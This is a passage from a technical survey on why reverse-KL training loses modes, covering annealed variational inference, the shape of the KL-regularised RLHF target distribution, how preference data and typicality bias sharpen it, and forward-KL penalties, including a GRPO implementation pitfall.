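This experiment is not a clean case of failed optimisation, because Fogliani and colleagues fixed the fitted weights at one half each, so the model could not match an 80/20 target. With one component on each mode, the reverse KL is ½·log(0.5/0.8) + ½·log(0.5/0.2), or 0.22. With both on the heavier mode, it is −log 0.8, which is also 0.22, so the collapsed fit was as good as the one that covered both modes. But without annealing they also saw collapse in normalizing flows, which don't have fixed weights, so the fixed weights are probably not the whole explanation.

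### Starting from a reference policy

A limited family of distributions is an unlikely reason for a large language model to lose whole modes. An autoregressive model predicts each token from all the previous ones, and any distribution over texts can be written as a product of such conditional probabilities. The model can therefore give probability to two different stories without giving it to blends of them. The reference policy belongs to the same family and often gives several kinds of answer already, so the network can represent more than one mode. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe foundation models as flexible, though their demonstration used a categorical distribution.

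However, a model that can represent many modes may still be unable to represent the particular target G_β. Suppose a maths problem can be tackled by two methods, which the reference policy uses equally often. Method A always works. Method B works half the time, and the model can't predict which attempts will fail. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, the target gives a third of its probability to successful uses of B and almost none to failures. The model can't use B without also producing failures, so the best policy it can represent uses B only 0.7% of the time. Here a limited family does make reverse KL lose a mode, because the model can't separate the good answers in that mode from the bad ones.

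As for failed optimisation, a reference policy is a much better starting point than a random state because it already gives some probability to many good answers. The random directions in Soletskyi and colleagues' mixtures carried no information about the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves for a mixture model that reverse KL preserves a mode the model already has, apart from losses due to overlap between the modes. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses forward KL, instead takes probability away from the old mode. This is the opposite of what the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" would suggest.

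Some of Soletskyi and colleagues' normalizing flows also began with two peaks, though in random directions. In every dimension they tried, up to 128, some of these flows avoided collapse at any distance between the modes, whereas flows that began with a single peak collapsed beyond a critical distance. Fogliani and colleagues' broad starting distribution is a weaker comparison for a language model, because it covered both modes without a separate peak on each.

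Failed optimisation is most plausible for answers that were already rare under the reference policy when reinforcement learning began. In the categorical calculation, the update for an answer is proportional to its current probability, and real training has to estimate that update from samples. An answer with probability 0.1% has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples. A language model's parameters also affect many answers at once, so an update that makes a common answer more likely can make a rare one less likely before training has sampled it.

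## How does annealing keep modes in variational inference?

Annealed training finishes on the original target, so annealing doesn't change which fit is best, only which fit training is likely to reach.

### The procedure

Annealed variational inference fits a distribution q to a target p in four steps.

1. Choose a power b well below 1 and replace the target with p^b, rescaled to sum to one.
2. Fit q to this flattened target by minimising the reverse KL.
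3. Raise b slightly and continue training from the current parameters.
4. Repeat until b reaches 1, then train on the original target until q stops changing.

The quantity 1/b is the temperature, so a small b is hot and raising b is cooling.

Raising the density to a small power b merges modes. In the earlier example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and +3, the density halfway between the peaks is 2.2% of the density at the peaks. This rises to 68% with b = 0.1 and 96% with b = 1/90, which leaves a single broad hill. A small power also evens out the weights. If two separate modes of the same shape hold 80% and 20% of the mass, b = 0.5 reduces their ratio from 4:1 to 2:1.

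Written out, the reverse KL to the flattened target is

KL(q‖p^b/Z_b) = −H(q) − b·E_q[log p] + log Z_b,

where H(q) is the entropy of q and Z_b is the constant that makes p^b sum to one. Z_b does not depend on q, so training can ignore it.

*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) also describes a common variant that starts from a simple distribution p_0 that the user chooses. The intermediate targets are proportional to p^b·p_0^(1−b), which moves from p_0 to p as b goes from 0 to 1.

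### Earlier forms of annealing

The idea began outside variational inference. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) reviews a version for clustering, which groups data points around a set of centres. Standard methods assign each point to its nearest centre, so the point has no influence on centres further away, and the method often stops at a poor grouping. Deterministic annealing lets every point belong partly to every cluster. It minimises the average distance between points and centres minus the temperature T times the entropy of the assignments. At a high T there is in effect one cluster, which splits into more as T falls. At T = 0 each point belongs to a single cluster.

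Ueda and Nakano, in *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, applied annealing to EM, a standard method for fitting mixtures. EM alternates between estimating which component produced each data point and updating the components to match. Ueda and Nakano raised the estimated probabilities to a power b and increased b by a factor of 1.4 at each step until it reached 1, where the objective is the ordinary likelihood. They tested this on 100 points from two Gaussians, one at −2 with 30% of the weight and one at +2 with 70%. From two bad starting points, ordinary EM put each component on the wrong peak, and annealed EM put both on the right ones. Neither method lost a peak, so the test shows that annealing can escape a poor solution but doesn't show whether it can recover a missing mode.

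In *Variational Tempering*, Mandt, McInerney and colleagues (2016) extended annealing to variational inference on large datasets. A Bayesian model multiplies a prior by a likelihood, and they raised only the likelihood to the power 1/T, just as 1/β in the RLHF target acts only on the reward. They did not temper the prior because some priors become extremely skewed when raised to a power, and training then gets stuck in its first iterations. For one gamma distribution, setting T = 2 lowers the median by more than five orders of magnitude.

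They attribute the benefit to the shape of the objective. The likelihood term has many local optima, while the entropy term is concave and is higher for more spread-out distributions. Weakening the likelihood term at first makes the objective smoother, and training has usually reached a good region by the time the local optima appear.

Their main test used topic models with 500 topics, fitted to newspaper articles, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia pages. On all three datasets, models fitted with annealing predicted held-out words better than those fitted with ordinary variational inference, and the slowest of three cooling schedules did best. These scores measure prediction, and a model can predict better without covering more modes.

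Finding a schedule by hand takes many runs, so Mandt and colleagues also treated the temperature as a random variable and inferred it from the data. A poor fit favours high temperatures, so the temperature falls as the fit improves during training. This method, called variational tempering, performed nearly as well as the best manual schedule or better.

### Why heating separates the components

Fogliani and colleagues give a theory of how annealing prevents mode collapse in a case simple enough to solve. They use the 80/20 target described earlier, with two Gaussians in 512 dimensions and R = 3. The fitted mixture, which they call the student, has weights fixed at one half each and means fixed at distance R from the origin. Training adjusts the directions of the means and the widths of the components.

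Dividing the reverse KL by b gives their loss,

L = −H(q)/b − E_q[log p] + constant.

The first term is the student's negative entropy, weighted by 1/b, and it falls as the student spreads out. The second is the cross-entropy, which falls as more of the student's samples land where the target is dense. Training trades off high entropy against low cross-entropy, and a high temperature favours entropy.

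The schedule is

b(t) = min(b_i^(1−t/t_0), 1).

The annealing schedule starts at b_i, grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, reaches 1 at time t_0 and stays there. Fogliani and colleagues chose b_i = 1/(10R²), which is 1/90, and t_0 = 25, or 500 training updates. With this schedule, one student mean went to each mode. Without annealing, both means went to the heavier mode, whether the student started narrow or wide.

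The wide start fails because the student doesn't stay wide. In high dimensions, each component's variance moves towards 1/b almost regardless of where the means are. If b is 1 from the beginning, the equations imply that a variance of 90 falls to 9 within 2.4 units of time, before the means can separate. Fogliani and colleagues also tried freezing the variance at its large starting value, but the student still collapsed. Their equations divide the repulsion between the means by b times the variance. Annealing keeps that product close to 1, but it is 90 for a wide student trained at b = 1, so the repulsion is very weak.

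Annealed training moves from a hot phase to a cold phase when b is around 1/R². In the hot phase, the components are much wider than the distance between the modes, and the entropy term dominates, driving the two means to opposite sides of the origin. The target pulls both means weakly, mostly towards the heavier mode, but the entropy term keeps them opposite each other, so they can't both move that way. If one mean leans slightly towards the heavier mode, the other leans equally far towards the lighter one. The target's pull then amplifies this difference exponentially.

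In the cold phase the components are narrow and barely overlap, so the repulsion vanishes and each mean moves independently. By the earlier rule, a mean goes to the lighter mode only if the cosine c of its angle to the heavier mode is below −ε, which is −0.077 here. If the hot phase has put the two means on opposite sides of this threshold, each is in a different mode's basin and stays there.

### The rate of cooling

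The probability of collapse follows from how far the hot phase separates the means. They need a difference in c of more than 2ε, or 0.154, when the cold phase begins. In 512 dimensions the difference between two random starting directions is typically about 0.06, so most runs start with too little. The hot phase multiplies the difference by e^I, which gives

P(collapse) = erf(ε·√d·e^(−I)),

where d is the dimension and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. For the schedule above,

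I = √(2/π)·(√(1−κ)/κ)·(√α − R·√b_i), with κ = log(1/b_i)/t_0.

Here κ is the annealing rate, the speed at which log b rises, and the formula assumes that κ is below 1. The hot phase ends at b = α/R². Fogliani and colleagues treat this switch as sudden, although it is gradual, and set α to about 0.85 to match their experiments. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the trade-off, but α is fitted to the data.

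With b_i = 1/90 and t_0 = 25, the hot phase multiplies the difference by about 11, and the formula gives a 17% chance of collapse. With no hot phase, I is zero and the formula gives about 99%. The earlier estimate for training without annealing was lower, at 92%, because it did not assume that the two means had already moved to opposite sides. The table applies the formula to other schedules for the same target.

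| Starting b | Annealing time t_0 | Rate κ | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 25 | 0.11 | 62% |
| 1/90 | 25 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 1/9,000 | 25 | 0.36 | 40% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 25 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 1/9,000 | 51 | 0.18 | 5% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 77 | 0.18 | 5% |

A schedule can start too cold. At b = 1/15 the hot phase is nearly over when training begins, and the means have little time to separate. (The formula is less accurate this close to the switch, so the 62% is rough.)

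Annealing can also start too hot for the time available. Raising the inverse temperature from 1/1,000,000 to 1 in 25 units of time requires fast cooling. For most of that time, the target is too flat to pull much on the means, so the difference between them barely grows. Nearly all the growth happens shortly before the switch, and fast cooling leaves little time for it.

This is also why the rate matters most once the starting temperature is high enough. When b_i is tiny, R·√b_i is close to zero and I depends only on κ. The last two rows start at very different temperatures but cool at the same rate, and they are about equally likely to collapse. Nobody knows R in advance, so Fogliani and colleagues advise lengthening the schedule when raising the starting temperature, to keep the rate from increasing.

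The shape of the schedule matters for the same reason. They report that schedules in which b rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1 do not help to avoid collapse. With the same b_i and t_0, such a schedule would leave the hot phase after about 2 units of time instead of 12.

Mandt and colleagues found an exception to this theory's prediction that slower cooling is always safer. Their learning rate shrank during training, so under slow cooling the model's parameters could almost stop changing before the target reached its final form. In their topic models, annealing from temperatures above 5 often did worse than no annealing. The Gaussian experiments avoided this problem by using a constant step size.

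### Flexible models and more modes

Fogliani and colleagues repeated the Gaussian experiment with trainable weights, which allow an exact match to the target. They found the same trade-off between starting temperature and annealing time, and a second kind of collapse in which one component's weight shrinks to zero. The second kind was common when training started very hot and cooled quickly.

They then replaced the student with RealNVP, a type of normalizing flow, and trained it 200 times for each schedule on an 80/20 target in 128 dimensions. Without annealing, or with too cold a start, the flow always collapsed. Each annealing time again had a best starting temperature, and with very hot starts the outcome depended almost entirely on the annealing rate. To detect collapse, they measured how widely the samples spread along the line between the modes. A flow could pass this test with only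 5% of its samples on the lighter mode, so the test shows whether the flow kept that mode but not whether it gave it the right weight.

A target with five Gaussian modes gave the same pattern. One mode held half the mass, the other four held an eighth each, and any two modes were about as far apart as in the two-mode target. All these targets are mixtures of equally wide, well-separated Gaussians, which is a favourable case for annealing.

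Gabrié describes mode collapse as intrinsic to the reverse-KL objective, because even very flexible models suffer from it. The RealNVP results suggest the narrower conclusion that the objective allows the full fit, but the path of training determines whether the model reaches it. Annealed training ends on the same objective as ordinary training, with b = 1, yet keeps modes that ordinary training loses.

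Tests on practical problems mostly combine annealing with forward KL. In *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators*, Schopmans and Friederich (2025) trained normalizing flows to sample the shapes of three small peptides. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the modes are too far apart for reverse KL to cover. At 1,200 kelvin (b = 0.25), reverse KL worked without mode collapse. They then cooled the flow in steps by drawing samples, reweighting them to the next lower temperature and fitting the flow to them with forward KL. The result supports the claim that heat lets reverse KL find all the modes, but it doesn't test whether reverse KL would have kept them during cooling.

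In *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025) also used forward KL, after finding that training with reverse KL tended to collapse. Their schedule raises b only when the fit is good enough, as measured by the effective sample size. This number estimates how many independent draws from the target a batch of the model's samples is equivalent to. Each increase in b lowers it, and the schedule waits for it to recover before raising b again. On a model of a biochemical oscillator, the method needed about a tenth of the computing time of a widely used sampling method. However, Schopmans and Friederich point out that an effective sample size calculated from the model's own samples can be high even when the model misses part of the target. A schedule that relies on it may therefore keep cooling after the model has lost a mode.

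### When modes change weight during annealing

When modes differ in width, their shares of the mass can change greatly as b rises. Raising a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance v to the power b multiplies its mass by a factor proportional to v^(d(1−b)/2), so heating shifts mass towards wide modes, especially in high dimensions. Suppose two well-separated modes in 10 dimensions have equal mass at b = 1, and one has twice the standard deviation of the other. At b = 0.5 the wide mode holds 97% of the mass. The narrow mode then has to regain almost half of the total during cooling, while the gap between them becomes harder to cross. The experiments on Gaussian mixtures avoided this difficulty because all their modes were equally wide.

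Annealing from a chosen starting distribution can have the same problem. *Learning Paths for Dynamic Measure Transport* (2025) gives an example that starts from a Gaussian at 0 and ends with two thirds of the mass at −8 and one third at 4. The nearer mode fills first. When b is 0.8, the farther mode holds only about 4% of the mass, and most of its share arrives at the very end. When the researchers computed velocities to carry samples along this path, almost none of the samples reached the farther mode. They propose a method that finds a different path. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) calls sudden jumps of mass like the one in this example "mass teleportation".

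Starting inside one of the target's modes is worse still. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Transport along Local Annealing Paths*, take a target with two equal Gaussian modes and anneal towards it from a distribution that matches one of them exactly. Half the mass has to move to the other mode, and the region in between stays nearly empty throughout. They prove that the total distance the mass must travel grows exponentially with the dimension. In 100 dimensions it is at least 640, although the shortest route between the two distributions is at most about 14. Their result concerns methods that transport samples continuously, so it doesn't carry over directly to every kind of variational inference. But it shows that annealing from a start that already favours one mode can be much harder than fitting from a neutral one.

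Chen and Liu avoid the problem by annealing each mode separately and estimating the weights afterwards, which requires finding the modes first.

### Conditions for annealing to work

The successful cases share four conditions.

- The target's density is known up to a constant. Training has to evaluate log p at any point the model samples, and it has to be able to flatten p on demand. It never needs the constant Z_b.
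- The target has several modes worth keeping. Annealing ends on the original target, so it can't add variety that the target lacks.
- One final temperature is privileged. Only b = 1 gives the distribution that the user wants. Stopping earlier leaves it too flat, and going further sharpens it: at b = 2, separate modes of the same shape with an 80/20 split become 94/6. Rose cools all the way to zero temperature because a clustering problem calls for one best solution, which is a different goal from keeping every mode.
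- The start is uninformed. In the Gaussian experiments the student's initial directions were random, so the hot phase had nothing useful to destroy. Gabrié gives the example of a folded protein, which can unfold completely at high temperature and then retains little information about its folded shape. RLHF starts from a trained reference policy, so it is least clear that it meets this condition.

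## What distribution does KL-regularised RLHF aim at?

The shape of G_β limits how much diversity any schedule can preserve. If G_β puts nearly all its probability on one mode, a policy that fits it perfectly will too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that common settings produce a narrow target like this, so diversity falls whichever training algorithm is used.

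### The ratio between two answers

The normalising constant Z in G_β is the same for every response, so it cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's:

G_β(y1)/G_β(y2) = [π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)] · exp([r(y1) − r(y2)]/β).

Taking logarithms gives

log[G_β(y1)/G_β(y2)] = log[π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)]/β.

The first term on the right is the reference policy's preference between the two responses, which β does not affect. The second is the difference in their rewards, divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues work through three cases.

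When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their relative probability under the target depends only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the better response is e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. A policy that matched this target would in practice never give the slightly worse response. At β = 0.1, the same gap gives a ratio of only 2.7. The two responses therefore have comparable probabilities only if their rewards differ by no more than about β. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight η doesn't help, because the target is then proportional to exp(r/η), which is also exponential in the reward.

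When the two responses have **equal rewards**, the second term is zero, so they keep their reference ratio at every β. Lowering β therefore can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible outputs and two equally rewarded modes, one 15 times as likely as the other under the reference, and the ratio was still 15 after training.

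**Unequal rewards and reference probabilities.** If the rarer response y2 has the higher reward, exactly one coefficient makes the two equally likely:

β = [r(y2) − r(y1)] / [log π_ref(y1) − log π_ref(y2)].

In their example, the common answer has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05, and the rare one has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The common answer is therefore 6.7 times as likely under the reference. The two are equally likely in the target distribution when β is 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. At β = 0.15 the common answer is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one. At 0.10 the rare answer is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is ten billion times as likely. Their probabilities are within a factor of two only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. The β that equalises two answers differs from pair to pair, so a coefficient that balances one pair will usually leave others unbalanced.

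These ratios compare single responses, whereas a mode of a language model is a kind of answer that many different texts can express. Adding up G_β over all the responses of kind A gives

G_β(A) = π_ref(A) · E[exp(r/β) | A] / Z,

where the average is over the reference policy's responses of that kind. If all of them earn the same reward, the formulas above apply to whole modes unchanged. If their rewards vary, a small β makes the best few responses count for nearly everything. Suppose the reference uses two kinds of story equally often. Every story of the first kind has reward 1. Of the second kind, 99% have reward 0.9 and 1% have reward 1.2. At β = 1 the target splits 52–48 in favour of the first kind. At β = 0.02 the second kind takes 99.5%, although its stories are worse on average.

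### An example with four answers

The table shows the target for a prompt with four possible answers. The first two are equally good, the third is slightly better but less common, and the fourth is wrong.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | – | – |
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.14 |
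| Target, β = 1 | 51% | 30% | 17% | 2% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 41% | 25% | 34% | 0% | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Target, β = 0.05 | 26% | 16% | 58% | 0% | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Target, β = 0.02 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0% | 1.10 | 0.17 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 nearly eliminates the wrong answer but leaves the entropy unchanged, because the probabilities of the three good answers become more even. Lowering it further to 0.02 raises the average reward by only 0.06 and removes most of the variety. An entropy of 1.08 nats corresponds to about 2.9 equally likely answers, and 0.17 nats to about 1.2.

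Answers 1 and 2 stay in the ratio 5 to 3 in every row because their rewards are equal. As β falls, answer 3 overtakes answer 2 at β = 0.144 and answer 1 at β = 0.083. Answer 3's reward advantage of 0.1 causes the whole collapse. If its reward were also 1.0, the target at β = 0.02 would give answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 53%, 32% and 16%, with an entropy of 0.99. A learned reward model could easily produce a difference of 0.1 by mistake, and the target would concentrate just as strongly.

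### The limit as β approaches zero

Let r_max be the highest reward that any response earns. Dividing every weight in the target by exp(r_max/β) changes nothing after rescaling, so

G_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(−[r_max − r(y)]/β).

As β goes to zero, the exponential stays at one for the highest-reward responses and goes to zero for all others. The limit is therefore the reference policy restricted to those responses. Its diversity depends on how many responses tie for the highest reward and how evenly the reference policy spreads its probability over them.

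With a verifiable reward, all correct answers receive the same reward. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that, as the KL coefficient goes to zero, the target distribution approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. This distribution is the closest to the reference in KL(π‖π_ref) among all those that always answer correctly. Its divergence from the reference is −log s, where s is the share of the reference's responses that are correct. If the reference is right a quarter of the time, the divergence is only about 1.4 nats.

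The target comes close to this limit even when β is large by current standards. At β = 0.1, the target's odds of a correct answer are e^10, or about 22,000, times the reference's. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the target solves it 99.6% of the time. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises that rate by less than half a percentage point and does not change the relative probabilities of the correct answers. β has a larger effect on problems that the reference almost never solves. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, the target succeeds 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

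GX-Chen and colleagues include equal verifiable rewards among the settings that produce a concentrated target. Their informal definition of a multimodal target requires every high-reward response to have a high probability, and a lopsided reference policy already fails that requirement before training. But when rewards are equal, the target is exactly as varied as the reference among correct answers, so the objective only preserves an existing imbalance. "Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes the effect of small reward differences at a small β. If policies trained with equal rewards still collapse onto a few of many comparable outcomes, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, something other than this target must be the cause.

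For any positive β, however small, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among answers tied for the highest reward, but when β is exactly zero, any distribution over those answers is optimal.

A learned reward model gives real-valued scores, so exact ties are rare and the target usually narrows to a single response as β approaches zero. At a positive β, the target consists mainly of responses whose reward is within a few multiples of β of the highest, weighted by their probability under the reference policy. For a rough calculation, suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, as in Ziegler and colleagues' normalisation. Weighting that curve by exp(r/β) raises its mean by 1/β without changing its width. At β = 0.1, the value they used for news articles, the target's average reward would be ten standard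 deviations above the reference's. Real rewards are unlikely to follow the curve that far, so the target would concentrate near the top of whatever range exists. It can still contain many wordings, or several kinds of answer, if they score almost equally well.

### How preference data sharpen the target

The people whose comparisons train a reward model often disagree about which response is better. The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ to 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). If a share p of raters prefer y, the best-fitting difference in reward is log[p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this into the ratio formula gives

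G_β(y)/G_β(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the same result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β), where p represents people's preferences. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and raters split 60–40, the target at β = 0.1 makes the preferred answer 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as the other, a split of about 98–2. An 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. Slocum and colleagues put typical coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising people's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power.

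They extend the result to more than two answers, where p becomes the share of people who like an answer best. In one example, an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose education and job training, 15% choose a universal basic income and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the target distribution puts 99.996% of its probability on the minimum wage.

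The formula suggests that the sharpening comes from the size of the KL coefficient, although Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty itself. At β = 1 the exponent is one, and with a neutral reference the target reproduces the raters' split exactly. But a coefficient that large also holds the policy close to the reference. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, separates the sharpening from the pull toward the reference.

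The same 60–40 split can arise because 60% of people firmly prefer one political answer and 40% firmly prefer the other, or because everyone is nearly indifferent between two synonyms. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward difference in both cases, and the target nearly eliminates the less popular option in both. This sharpening is useful when people make random mistakes about which answer is correct, because it acts like a majority vote and removes those mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of the disagreement is probably noise.

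The exponent is 1/β only when training uses the reward on the scale of the fitted Bradley–Terry model, so normalising the rewards can weaken or strengthen the sharpening. DPO does not normalise rewards, so the formula applies directly to its β.

#### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it would cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. They write the reward as

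r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, and the reference policy's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. (They also include a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt, and so cancels.) Since exp(α·log π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), the target becomes

G_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Any positive α pushes the exponent above one, so answers with equal true usefulness no longer keep their reference proportions. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 3-to-1 preference in the reference becomes 9 to 1. Lowering β strengthens this effect, but it would not change the proportions if the rewards were equal and unbiased.

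One estimate of α uses 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the fitted α was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

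*Verbalized Sampling* fits these values of α using the average log-likelihood per token, but its formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they can't be substituted directly into the exponent. For responses of T tokens, the matching exponent is 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and 200 tokens, this is 1.03, whereas direct substitution would give 6.7.

Typicality bias can still shift the balance between whole kinds of answer. In the matched pairs, a likelihood advantage of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by at least 1.42. At β = 0.1, the target distribution raises this factor to the 10th power, which is about 33. Suppose the reference model produces a conventional plot and an unconventional one equally often, but spreads the unconventional one over more texts, each less likely. If the two plots differ by one standard deviation in average likelihood,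 typicality bias alone would turn the even split into about 33 to 1.

The evidence for the bias is weaker than the algebra. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or organisation, which could raise both likelihood and helpfulness, so some of the fitted α may reflect real quality. In a broader check, five pretrained models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs across four preference datasets. This tendency is consistent but modest, and one of the datasets was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

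Collecting more comparisons would not remove either kind of sharpening, because such effects come from the objective and not from errors in estimating it (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*). Supervised fine-tuning instead targets the distribution of the data themselves. Skobelev et al. tested four models on survey questions. Before fine-tuning, three of them repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did, going by each model's median. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to the human rate.

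### Penalising forward KL instead

If reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them, an obvious proposal is to change the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe the type of divergence as a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse in training with verifiable rewards. The simplest version of the idea maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π_ref‖π).

This penalty discourages the policy from dropping the reference's answers, but it also changes the target. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not improve the objective, so r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) has to equal the same constant Λ for every response. Rearranging gives

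π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is above the highest reward and takes the one value that makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues give a full proof.

Under a forward-KL penalty, probability falls with the inverse of the reward gap instead of exponentially, which makes the target less extreme but can still leave it concentrated. If two answers are equally likely under the reference, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better one is favoured by about 200 to 1, compared with 10^43 to 1 under a reverse-KL penalty, and the worse one still gets only 0.5% of the probability. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio under both penalties. As β goes to zero, both targets approach the reference distribution restricted to its highest-reward answers.

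In the four-answer example, forward and reverse KL give almost the same entropy at an average reward of 1.084. Forward KL reaches that reward at β = 0.02, where its target probabilities are 10%, 6%, 84% and 0.1% and its entropy is 0.54 nats. Reverse KL reaches it at β = 0.03, with an entropy of 0.55 nats. At β = 0.02, reverse KL has a higher average reward, 1.097, but an entropy of only 0.17 nats. Other rewards and references could give a different result.

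The objective is also not a forward-KL fit to this target. Fitting a policy to a fixed distribution h by forward KL means averaging the gradient of log π(y) over samples from h, as in supervised fine-tuning. The gradient of the new objective is

E_π[r(y)·∇log π(y)] + β·E_{π_ref}[∇log π(y)].

The first part is still ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's samples, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses. A good answer that the policy has almost stopped giving therefore gets support in proportion to its probability under the reference, which may be far below its share of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed h reproduces the sum of the two parts, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward.

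Fitting G_β with forward KL would require samples from G_β, which are generally impractical to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling many responses and fine-tuning on the high-scoring ones approximates this fit. Kruszewski and colleagues also keep the target fixed, at the reference with its wrong answers filtered out, and vary the divergence used to fit it. Changing the fitting divergence affects how training approaches the target, whereas a forward-KL penalty changes the target itself.

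### When the code penalises a different KL

Some training runs use a forward-KL penalty by accident. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, traced this to a common way of implementing GRPO. For each sample, the program computes

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

and adds it to the loss. Averaged over the policy's samples, the expression equals KL(π‖π_ref), because π_ref/π averages to one. It also fluctuates less than the logarithm alone, so it is a good way to measure the divergence.

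The error arises because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, although changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. The derivative of the logarithm averages to zero. The derivative of π_ref/π averages to −E_{π_ref}[∇log π(y)], which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). (Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL because it reverses the intended order.) Training then pulls the policy towards the forward-KL optimum, β·π_ref/(Λ − r), instead of G_β. In a test with 100 possible outputs and random rewards, the policy did converge to the forward-KL optimum.

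Using the log-ratio alone as the loss adds noise but no penalty, because its gradient averages to zero. Half the squared log-ratio has the correct gradient. Subtracting β times the log-ratio from each sampled response's reward also gives the correct gradient, provided the policy gradient applies the resulting total to the whole response.

Most language-model implementations apply the penalty token by token, and a token-level loss ignores how each token affects which tokens can follow. With the expression above, the loss compares next-token distributions in the forward direction, but on text that the policy wrote. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of the KL in either direction between the two models' distributions over whole responses, so even the forward-KL formula is only approximate for such runs.

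The faulty penalty's practical effect depends on how far the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The faulty and correct penalties gave much the same reward at each distance from the reference, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the distributions are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the faulty one made little progress. They suspect the difference could also matter in long reinforcement learning runs, but did not test this.

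*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a training method with a corrected KL objective that scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics. The method also changes how it weights samples and updates the reference policy during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the correction alone. In GRPO experiments that vary β, the coefficient can control G_β, a forward-KL target or, if the loss uses the logarithm alone, only the amount of noise, depending on the implementation.

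## Why can training lose answers that its target keeps?

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the target G_β keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy for every β above zero. Yet policies trained with such rewards often converge to one of them. The best argument for blaming reverse KL is that it averages over the policy's own samples, so training provides little information about answers the policy rarely gives, even if they are common in the target.

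### The update for a single answer

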